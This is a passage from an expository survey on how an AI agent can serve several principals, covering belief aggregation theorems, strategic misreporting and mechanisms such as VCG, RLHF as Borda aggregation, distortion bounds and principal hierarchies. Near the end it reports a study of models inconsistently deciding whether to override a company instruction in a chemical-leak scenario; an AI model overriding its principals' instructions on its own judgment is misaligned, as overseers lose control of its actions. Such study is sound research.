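Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to choose only Pareto optimal options. The only methods that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member.

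Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result from Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a rational person's choices reveal both probabilities and utilities. If the group satisfies the same axioms as its members and respects their unanimous strict preferences, then under some technical conditions it must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utility function. Under a stronger Pareto condition, no solution exists.

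The conflict in the cake example arises because an agent that respects every unanimous preference and indifference maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. With equal weights, Alice's share of a red cake counts nine times as much as Bob's, and the reverse is true for a green cake. A person with one belief and one utility function would value the shares in the same proportion whatever the colour. The agent can match such a person only if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs or one of them has no weight.

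Critch and Russell's agent avoids the impossibility by having a utility function that depends on colour. In effect, it prefers that Alice have red cakes and Bob have green ones, although neither cares about colour. Mongin reports that most writers on the problem would instead drop the Pareto principle and keep the requirement that the group be rational. He thinks spurious unanimity is a reason to drop the Pareto principle even for someone who doubts that a group must obey Savage's axioms.

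### Pooling the beliefs first

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle only for options whose possible outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that this restricted principle holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs:

$$P(E) = \sum_i v_i P_i(E), \qquad \sum_i v_i = 1$$

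The proof starts from an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Suppose the group chooses between two options. The first gives $x$ if the event happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and the second gives $y$ if the event happens and $x$ if it doesn't. Every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too, which means it also assigns the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to other events. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative coefficients requires stronger conditions.

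With equal coefficients, the agent gives red a probability of 50% and splits the cake. It would also stop the duel, since each gentleman's expected utility under the pooled belief is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already noticed that all of a panel's experts may prefer one option while another has the higher expected utility when their probabilities and utilities are averaged. He thought the choice should be based on the averages.

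If the agent uses one pooled belief for everyone, it can also maximise an ordinary weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with weights that never have to change. The agent can still learn which principal makes better forecasts, because Bayes' rule multiplies each coefficient $v_i$ in the pooled belief by the probability that principal $i$ gave to the observation. After a red cake, Alice's forecasts count nine times as much as Bob's, but her wishes still count the same as his. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, her better forecast would also give her utility more weight in the agent's later decisions.

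People are often unsure of their own probabilities and may only be able to give a range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result by Danan and co-authors for this case. If the group must respect unanimity whenever its members' tastes agree, every belief in the group's range must be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. For the cake, the chance of red could then be anywhere between 10% and 90%. An agent that weights Alice's and Bob's utilities equally would split the cake whichever of these values it used.

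Averaging can go badly wrong, however, when people have different information. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it without showing the other, and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 5%, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both answer 5%, any average of their answers is 5%. But the observer can work out that both drew a white ball, so the number is certainly even.

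The restricted Pareto principle does not prevent this mistake. It applies to a bet on the event because both people give the event the same probability, so the agent must follow their shared preference to bet against a certainty. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this kind of case as "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Marcus Pivato.

### Disagreements that survive discussion

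The two people with the urn could correct their mistake by telling each other their answers. Each would realise that the other had drawn a white ball and change their answer to 100%. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind. If two people start from the same probabilities and their updated probabilities are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the updated probabilities must be equal.

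Critch and Russell also assume common knowledge. Before choosing a policy, Alice and Bob must know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own further. By Aumann's theorem, two rational people can then disagree only if they started with different prior probabilities. Critch and Russell's theorem is therefore meant for disagreements that remain after everyone has shared what they know, which are probably much rarer than the disagreements people begin with.

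If Bob has seen the baker's order book and Alice has not, the agent should not bet on her 90% as if it were her considered view, because she would want to see the book first. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for Bob's information, but leaves open how to arrange such trades.

### Why principals may refuse the pooled agent

Even after a full discussion, Alice may remain convinced that the cake will be red. An agent with pooled beliefs then offers her 20 when she expects 27 from the bet. Critch's main argument for respecting the principals' own beliefs is that they must first agree to share an agent. If they find the terms unattractive, each may build a separate one. A couple could end up with domestic robots that conflict with each other, and Critch fears that two countries could enter an arms race that leaves each with less time to make its system safe.

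Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy their own robot instead. Each expects to get 22 this way because each is confident of reaching the cake first. The neutral observer expects each of them to get only 10, because the robots would ruin much of the cake fighting over it.

| Arrangement | What Alice and Bob each expect | What the neutral observer expects for each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate robots | 22 | 10 |
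| Shared agent that splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Shared agent that settles the bet | 27 | 15 |
| Shared agent that settles the bet 30% of the time and otherwise splits | 22.1 | 18.5 |

By the observer's estimate, the agent that always splits is the best arrangement, but Alice and Bob would turn it down and end up with the worst. They would accept the agent that settles the bet. This gives a designer good reason to allow some betting, but only enough to keep both of them from leaving. They would also accept the last arrangement in the table, which is not Pareto optimal by their own beliefs but avoids most of the loss by the observer's estimate.

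Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the principals remain willing to honour the contract once its bets have been settled. Bob may agree to the bet in advance and still object when the cake turns out red and he gets nothing. Such willingness seems realistic for a cake, but much less so for two countries that share a powerful system, if one of them has just lost most of its influence because of a wrong forecast. One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that people would agree to such a policy at all, because in practice they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

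## Whether the principals report truthfully

The cake bet works only if the agent knows what Alice and Bob really believe. An agent usually has to ask its principals what they want and believe, or infer it from what they do. A principal who knows how the agent will use her answer may do better by giving a false one. Suppose plans A, C and D have these new values, already scaled from 0 to 1:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Honest sum | Alice's false report | New sum |
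|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob report honestly, the agent chooses C. If Alice falsely reports 0 for C, the agent chooses A, so she gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.8. Scaling does not prevent this, because her false values also run from 0 to 1. If Bob responds by reporting 0 for A, A and C tie at 1 each, and the sum now just counts first choices.

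Real principals can have motives to misreport. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) points out that surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators often have conflicting aims, which can skew the preferences they report.

### Rankings can be false too

Asking for rankings instead of values stops Alice from exaggerating numbers, but she can still lie about where she ranks plan C. Her honest ranking is A, C, D and Bob's is C, A, D. Under a Borda count that gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, A and C tie with 3 points each. If Alice moves C to last place, A beats C by 3 points to 2. If Bob also moves A to last place, all three plans tie with 2 points, and a random tie-break has a one-in-three chance of selecting D, the plan they both like least.

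Ranking policies by volume does not remove the incentive to misreport either. With honest reports, max-quantile chooses C about 62% of the time and A otherwise. If Alice claims that C is worth no more than D, it chooses C 47% of the time. She gains about 0.04 and Bob loses about 0.12.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem is general. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when a rule uses no randomness, at least three outcomes can win, and the principals may rank the outcomes in any way. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same principal's favourite. Gibbard's version covers any procedure, whether people submit numbers, rankings or something else.

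He later extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule must then be a lottery over rules that each either let one principal alone determine the result or restrict it to two fixed options. If the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, the earlier lottery over the principals' favourites.

These theorems assume that principals may rank the policies in any order. Principals who rank policies by expected return can't hold every ranking, because the values of two policies determine the value of any mixture of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this leaves room for more strategyproof rules, though nobody has a complete description of them. Under any such rule, the other principals' reports fix a menu of results that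 Alice can bring about, and the rule gives her the one she likes best. Adding up the rewards fails this test in the example, because Alice gets C if she reports truthfully but could get A by misreporting.

### Rules that resist lying, and what they cost

Random dictatorship gives Alice no reason to lie, since her report matters only when the agent draws her name. But it misses compromises. In the example, it gives Alice an expected 0.85 and Bob 0.6, a total of 1.45 instead of 1.7. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, where a few people have a strong preference and most others have a weak opposite one. They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total.

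Taking the median of the principals' requests gives none of them a reason to misreport, provided the options lie along a line and each principal likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The economist Hervé Moulin studied such rules in 1980. Suppose three people want a thermostat set to 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If the agent takes the average, 21, the third person can get 25 by asking for 37. If it takes the median, 20, asking for 37 changes nothing, and she can move the median only by asking for less than 20, which makes the room colder. But the median ignores how strongly she feels, even if she is ill and the others would hardly notice a warmer room. Also, the options in most policy choices don't lie along a single line.

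Payments can make the honest sum work. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which Stanford's chapter sets out, the agent follows the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest sum of reported returns and charges each principal for the loss she causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_{\pi} \sum_{j \neq i} J_j(\pi) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} J_j(\pi^*)$$

If the values in the table are amounts of money, honest reports lead to C. Alice pays nothing, because C is also Bob's favourite. Bob pays 0.3, because without him Alice would have had 1 instead of 0.7. If Alice lies to get A, she pays the 0.8 that Bob loses and keeps 0.2. What she is left with after paying equals the total value to everyone minus an amount she can't influence, so she wants the agent to maximise the true total.

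This does not lower the welfare the chosen policy produces, but it assumes that everyone can express their values in money and that a unit of money is worth the same to each of them. The agent also has to solve one planning problem with all the principals, plus one for each principal with that principal left out. The payments must leave the group, because giving Alice a share that depends on her report could give her a reason to lie again.

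Fake identities also defeat the mechanism. If Alice invents a second person and both claim to want only A, then A wins by 2.2 to 1.0. Either could drop out without changing the result, so neither pays anything. And few people would accept a system in which payments influence who gets a donor heart.

### Learning from what people do

Fickinger and colleagues study principals who show what they want instead of stating it. In their multi-principal assistance game, each of $N$ people has a private reward function. Each person first performs a task, and the robot records the trajectory. It then uses all the trajectories to choose its own behaviour, with the aim of maximising the sum of the people's rewards. Person $i$ chooses her demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

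$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i\big(g(\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N)\big)\right]$$

where $g$ is the robot's procedure for turning demonstrations into behaviour, and $\beta$ is how much the direct results of her demonstration matter to her compared with what the robot does later. If $\beta$ is 0, the demonstration is only a message, and Gibbard's theorem applies to it as it does to a ballot.

One common procedure makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. If Alice demonstrates 10 minutes of cleaning and Bob wants the robot to clean for 20, he can demonstrate 30 to bring the average to 20. A computer can find the best false demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent manipulation. In a test by Fickinger and colleagues on a small grid, one person did best by being honest when the two people shared some goals, but not when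 their goals were entirely different.

In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter messages. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a remedy, the collegial mechanism, in which the robot learns from demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Suppose all returns are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A person who gives a demonstration worse than her best loses at least $\beta$, and the robot's response can gain her at most $M$. So if $\beta > M$, she never benefits from giving a worse demonstration, whatever procedure the robot uses. But Fickinger and colleagues define $M$ as the largest reward for a single step, and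 with that definition $\beta > M$ is enough only for one-step tasks. Over $T$ steps a lie could gain her up to $TM$, so $\beta$ would have to be larger than $TM$.

Lower stakes also encourage truthful reporting. Suppose three people vote on three options, each person's values for the options add up to 1, and a random draw breaks ties. If one of the others votes for Alice's second choice and the other votes for her third, a vote for her favourite leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. She does better by voting for her second choice if it is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If voting for an option also gives her that option once, in addition to the result of the vote, the share falls to a ninth.

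Even when people demonstrate honestly, the robot may learn too little, because it sees only each person's favourite action, and the best compromise may be nobody's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out an action for a person only the first time she picks it. An impatient person then picks the actions in order of preference, which reveals her ranking. With $m$ actions, the best possible total reward can still exceed the robot's expected total by a factor of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

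The larger problem is whether $\beta$ is high enough. It could be if people train a robot during months of ordinary work and the robot then acts for them briefly. If an agent learns for a day and then acts for years, a principal loses little by lying compared with what they can gain.

### Truthful training on human feedback

Developers who train an agent on people's comparisons face the same problem. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a form of payment in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each rater gives probabilities for the possible answers and wants the combined opinion to be close to her own. The system imposes costs that make truthful reporting each rater's best choice, and the combined opinion maximises total welfare. As with VCG, the guarantee assumes that raters trade influence against costs at a fixed rate.

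Without payments, much welfare can be lost whether or not the method is strategyproof. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine a method that estimates each rater's reward function and then combines the estimates. They prove that a single strategic rater can reduce total welfare almost to zero by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one rater dictate the outcome or choose between at most two fixed options. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the fixed options may be almost worthless to all the raters.

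They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of the agent's behaviour, takes the median weight for every feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. Up to constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by lying and the welfare lost are

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

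Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per rater. The factors $\kappa$ and $\kappa^*$ are large when the comparisons provide little information about all possible policies or about the best one, respectively. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. Adding raters reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second, so each rater must also make more comparisons.

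The guarantee requires the median to approach the average as the number of raters grows, which fails if most raters slightly prefer short answers and a minority badly needs long ones. Rewards must also be linear in known features, and the agent must be able to set each feature independently of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to MDPs under the same independence condition, but an agent with limited time often can't meet it, because more time on Alice's task leaves less for Bob's.

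Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for ordinary training, which pools everyone's comparisons without estimating individual rewards. The trained model has the same average effect on welfare as an agent that answers each query by picking a rater at random and copying her choice. This procedure is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting, if raters always pick the answer they prefer. But if their choices are partly random, a rater who would honestly pick an answer 60% of the time can gain by picking it every time.

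The result assumes that training and deployment queries have the same distribution, and that the model chooses answers in the proportions it learned instead of always giving the most popular one. Each query is also a separate choice between two answers, so the result doesn't cover an agent whose early actions limit its later ones.

Some researchers train the rule itself, with a penalty based on the most that any principal could gain by lying. In the opening example, Alice could gain at most 0.3. An and Du warn that the search for profitable lies can miss the best ones, so a rule may seem truthful in training even though a principal could still profit from a lie the search missed.

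### What repetition changes

When decisions repeat, a person can sometimes lie without worsening the current outcome for themselves and gain more influence later. Sequential Phragmén, one of the proportional voting rules discussed earlier, gives priority to people who carry a smaller load from past decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob both like $a$ in the first round, but in the second Alice wants $b$ and Bob wants $c$. If both are honest, each carries a load of 1/2 after the first round, and the second round is a tie. If Alice pretends not to like $a$, it still wins with Bob's approval, but Bob carries the whole load, so $b$ wins the second round.

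Under Critch and Russell's changing weights, a principal can gain by lying about their beliefs. In the cake example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and reporting this honestly gives her an expected utility of 27. Suppose she claims to be only 50% sure. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 5/9 of Bob's instead of 1/9, so the agent splits the cake. By her real beliefs, her expected utility rises to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob's, by his own beliefs, falls from 27 to 18.

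If the agent can check forecasts afterwards, it can remove some of these incentives. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report how likely a road is to be congested and want as much influence as possible over time. Suppose a worker's next weight is 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 for congested, 0 for clear), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the chance of congestion is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60%, but 0.6 if she reports 80% or more.

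Hao and Duan instead multiply each weight by $1 - \alpha(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. This worker's expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.28 if she reports 80%, so she does best by reporting honestly. With $N$ workers and $T$ rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best worker by at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With ten workers, this bound is about 0.1 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over 100,000. Using the median of the reports would also give workers no reason to misreport, but the excess error per round need not shrink, because the median doesn't take workers' past accuracy into account.

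The guarantee requires an outcome that someone can verify, such as data from road sensors, but no sensor can measure how much plan C is worth to Alice. The guarantee also assumes that workers care only about their weight, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues think raters usually care about what the agent ends up doing.

Alice's past behaviour can provide some evidence, however. If she claims that C is worthless to her but chooses it over D whenever she decides alone, the agent has reason to doubt the claim. To keep up the lie, she would have to choose D and lose 0.7 each time, which is the kind of loss that Fickinger and colleagues rely on. But the agent has to observe such choices, and she may avoid making them where it can see. It also has to allow for honest changes of mind, or it will punish people for them.

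## Language models trained on many people's feedback

Even if every rater is honest, developers who train a language model on feedback must turn many people's conflicting judgements into one way of behaving. Researchers have studied this more closely than any other practical case of acting for many people at once. However, raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and most of the theory treats each prompt as a separate election with the answers as candidates. This is equivalent to choosing one action in one state of an MDP. The results apply to a long task only if people compare complete attempts at it, or if no step affects later ones.

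### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The developers pool all the comparisons and fit one Bradley-Terry reward to them:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

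A's Borda score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C's is 0.4. B also gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the two orders always agree when the reward is unrestricted, meaning that training can give each answer any number, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley-Terry curve. Training chooses the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely, so it minimises

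$$-\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

where $y$ and $z$ are two randomly drawn answers. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the share of comparisons that $y$ actually wins, which is its Borda score, expressed as an average. The left-hand side is the share that the model predicts, which depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with it. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

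In the example, the fitted reward matches each answer's average but predicts the wrong winner between A and B. B's reward is only 0.31 higher than A's, but further training can magnify this difference. If the original model gives each answer a third of the time and training multiplies these probabilities by $e^{10r}$, the new model will answer B about 95% of the time.

B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% rank A last. If first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to everyone, B has an average value of 0.7 and A has 0.6. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

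The result also depends on seemingly technical decisions about which answers to include and how to process the ratings. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%, even though every rater considers C worse than B. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts each answer's majority victories, and A wins because it beats both other answers.

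### Near-duplicates

A language model often phrases the same answer in several ways. Suppose the candidates include four versions of A that differ only in wording, and raters are evenly split between them. Each version now has a Borda score of 3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7. B scores 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6, so a version of A wins even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of A then share the weight that A had alone, and B wins again. They report a proof that adding near-copies of an answer cannot change the rewards much if raters' preferences change gradually as answers change. As with the thermostat's settings, someone still has to decide how close two answers are.

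### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

A real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates the reward from features of the answer instead of giving each answer its own number. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about a broad family of training methods that includes Bradley-Terry. Under these methods, a reward linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

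A small example shows how this can happen. Four answers differ in two features:

| Answer | Jokes | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Plain but slightly clearer | 0 | 0.1 |
| One joke | 1 | 0 |
| Three jokes | 3 | 1 |

All raters value clarity, but 80% always prefer the answer with more jokes and 20% always prefer the one with fewer. If jokes have a positive weight, a linear reward predicts that an answer with three jokes will beat a plain answer more often than an answer with one joke will. But both win 80% of the time, because the same raters prefer the answer with jokes in each comparison. The best fit compensates by giving clarity a negative weight, which lowers the score of the three-joke answer because it is also the clearest. The fitted reward is about 0.79 times the number of jokes minus 0.58 times the clarity, so the clearer of the two plain answers scores lower, even though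 every rater prefers it.

This could not happen with an unrestricted reward, because the Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. Developers often train the features together with the reward, which gives the model more freedom than it has in this example. But Halpern and colleagues note that later work found the same failure in richer classes of reward.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

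*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare is lost because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

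They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a reliability $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

This case, built like the one in their proof, shows why some loss is unavoidable. At $\beta = 5$, suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group almost always picks A. The second group cares so little that it picks A by mistake 38% of the time. A therefore wins about half of its comparisons with each other answer, and the other answers tie with each other. A developer who sees one comparison from each user cannot tell which of the many answers is A, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other answer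 only 0.08, a ratio of 2.5.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in pairwise comparisons, never does worse than this kind of example requires. The proof is short. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\beta(u-v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, so the average of the left-hand side is at least 0. If $W$ is the average utility of the Nash policy and $W^*$ that of the best one, it follows that $W/4 \ge \ell W^*$, and therefore

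$$\frac{W^*}{W} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This limit is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.5 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$. It rises with $\beta$ because people who never make mistakes reveal nothing about how much they care. For large $\beta$, Gölz and colleagues compare the two methods as follows:

| Limit on the trained model | Worst case for a pooled reward | Worst case for Nash learning |
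|---|---|---|
| None | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 |
| Must stay close to the original model | Grows at least exponentially with β | About β/2 |

Their example of the exponential loss uses three answers. Take $\beta = 10$ and suppose nearly all users value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but three in 10,000 value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Answers are compared with C more than 10,000 times as often as with A or B. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often than A because of the few users who value it, so B gets a higher reward. If the original model hardly ever gives C and must stay close to how it behaved, training can only shift it between A and B, and it shifts towards B because B's reward is higher. Average utility is then 0.0003 instead of about 0.1.

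The example needs very lopsided data, although many near-copies of C would have the same effect. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when developers draw the comparisons from the original model. These figures are all worst cases, so they show what each method can guarantee but are a poor guide to typical results. They also assume the same $\beta$ for everyone, which amounts to assuming how users' utilities compare.

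Their proof for Nash learning requires only that the set of permitted policies be closed and convex. An agent that can randomise between whole policies at the start of a task has such a set. The limit should therefore also hold for long tasks if people compare complete attempts and each attempt has a value between 0 and 1. The method would still treat each attempt as a single option and would need enough comparisons to cover them.

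Without the assumption about mistakes, the loss can be much larger because it can grow with the number of answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this by assuming that utilities are linear in a fixed number of features. Its limits on the loss depend on the number of features, not the number of answers, so adding a duplicate answer does not weaken them.

Asking each person for more than one comparison would also help. With only one comparison per person, developers can't tell whether raters are evenly split between two strong preferences or don't care, because the vote is tied in both cases. They therefore can't apply a fairness formula that treats the two cases differently. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out how tastes vary across the population, under suitable assumptions about how utilities depend on features.

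### A reward for each person or group

Developers can also learn several rewards and combine them afterwards. In the opening example, suppose again that first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Averaging the two groups' rewards, weighted by group size, selects B. Maximin selects A a third of the time and B otherwise, which gives each group an expected reward of 2/3. Developers can no longer choose between averaging and maximin once training has merged the comparisons into one reward.

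Learning a separate reward for each person is difficult because each person supplies few comparisons. Park and colleagues assume that everyone's reward depends on the same small set of features and that people differ only in how they weight them. The researchers can then learn the features from everyone's data and use each person's own data only to learn a short list of weights. When there is too little data even for that, they sort people into clusters and learn one reward per cluster, which needs less data but describes each person less accurately. They then combine the rewards with a family of rules from social choice theory. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and co-authors proposed in 2024, instead follows the egalitarian principle and aims to help the worst-off group.

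Park and colleagues also consider raters who state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. The probabilities give more information than a single choice and do not require a theory of how choices depend on rewards. Park and colleagues claim that their way of pooling the probabilities is equivalent to their way of combining rewards if each probability is proportional to the exponential of a reward. In the simplest case, this pooling method is the geometric pooling described earlier, so raters who state extreme probabilities again have more influence.

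Once developers know which groups a user belongs to, the model can give different people different answers. Suppose half of all users value one answer at 1 and a second at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average utility of 0.5, but giving each group its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

A user may belong to several groups at once, such as young people, experts and parents. Ten groups can produce over a thousand combinations, with too little data on most of them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) keep one lottery over answers for each group rather than for each combination. A user receives a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries, and each comparison she makes updates all of them. They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the guarantee that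 Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups increase it. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the model is allowed to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, divided into six overlapping groups. A second test used 1,497 artificial raters, which they made from a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under sixteen personas. The algorithms saw one simulated comparison per rater, and the researchers measured the results on the ratings of people left out of the training. The table gives the distortion for the group that did worst:

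| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of group lotteries | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups helped in both tests. In the coffee test, however, serving the four coffees at random did almost as well for the worst-off group as the new method, and better than Nash learning. The researchers required every lottery to stay fairly close to an even split, so no coffee could get more than about 73% of the probability. This limited both the possible gain and the possible harm. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and describe both studies as exploratory.

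### Ranking the principals

Conflicts also arise after training, when the people involved in a conversation want different things. Developers mostly settle these by ranking the principals. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude broadly put the company's rules first, then the instructions of operators (businesses that build products on the model), and then those of users.

Like lexicographic priority, such an order works best when the principals differ in authority. It provides no way to choose between two users of the same rank, such as two teammates who share an agent. It also needs separate rules for people outside the conversation, who give no instructions.

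An order of priority is useful only if the model applies it consistently. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine leading models in three situations, each ending in a single decision. In the first, an agent detects a chemical leak. The company has instructed it to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene. The second involves selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the third involves a question about data policy that the company would rather answer with a link.

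Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts, varied the stakes over five levels, and ran each combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently in all three situations. They conclude that these agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three scripted dilemmas can't support a conclusion that broad, and 99 points is the largest shift they found, not a typical one. Their test also counts an even split between acting and waiting as a failure, so it would penalise an agent that deliberately tossed a fair coin between two principals. But a coin toss would not explain why the wording matters, and a user could not rely on a priority that changes with the wording.

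### The case against aggregating preferences

Some critics think that combining preferences is the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters often judge whether an answer is harmful or follows instructions, which is different from saying what would make their own lives better. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers may measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the claims of the copyright holders, who might reasonably have a veto. If most raters do not notice a form of discrimination, weighting raters equally will teach the model to ignore it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

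This is a good objection to averaging whatever raters say. But a veto and unequal weights are also ways of combining people's judgements, so the objection is about which rule to use.

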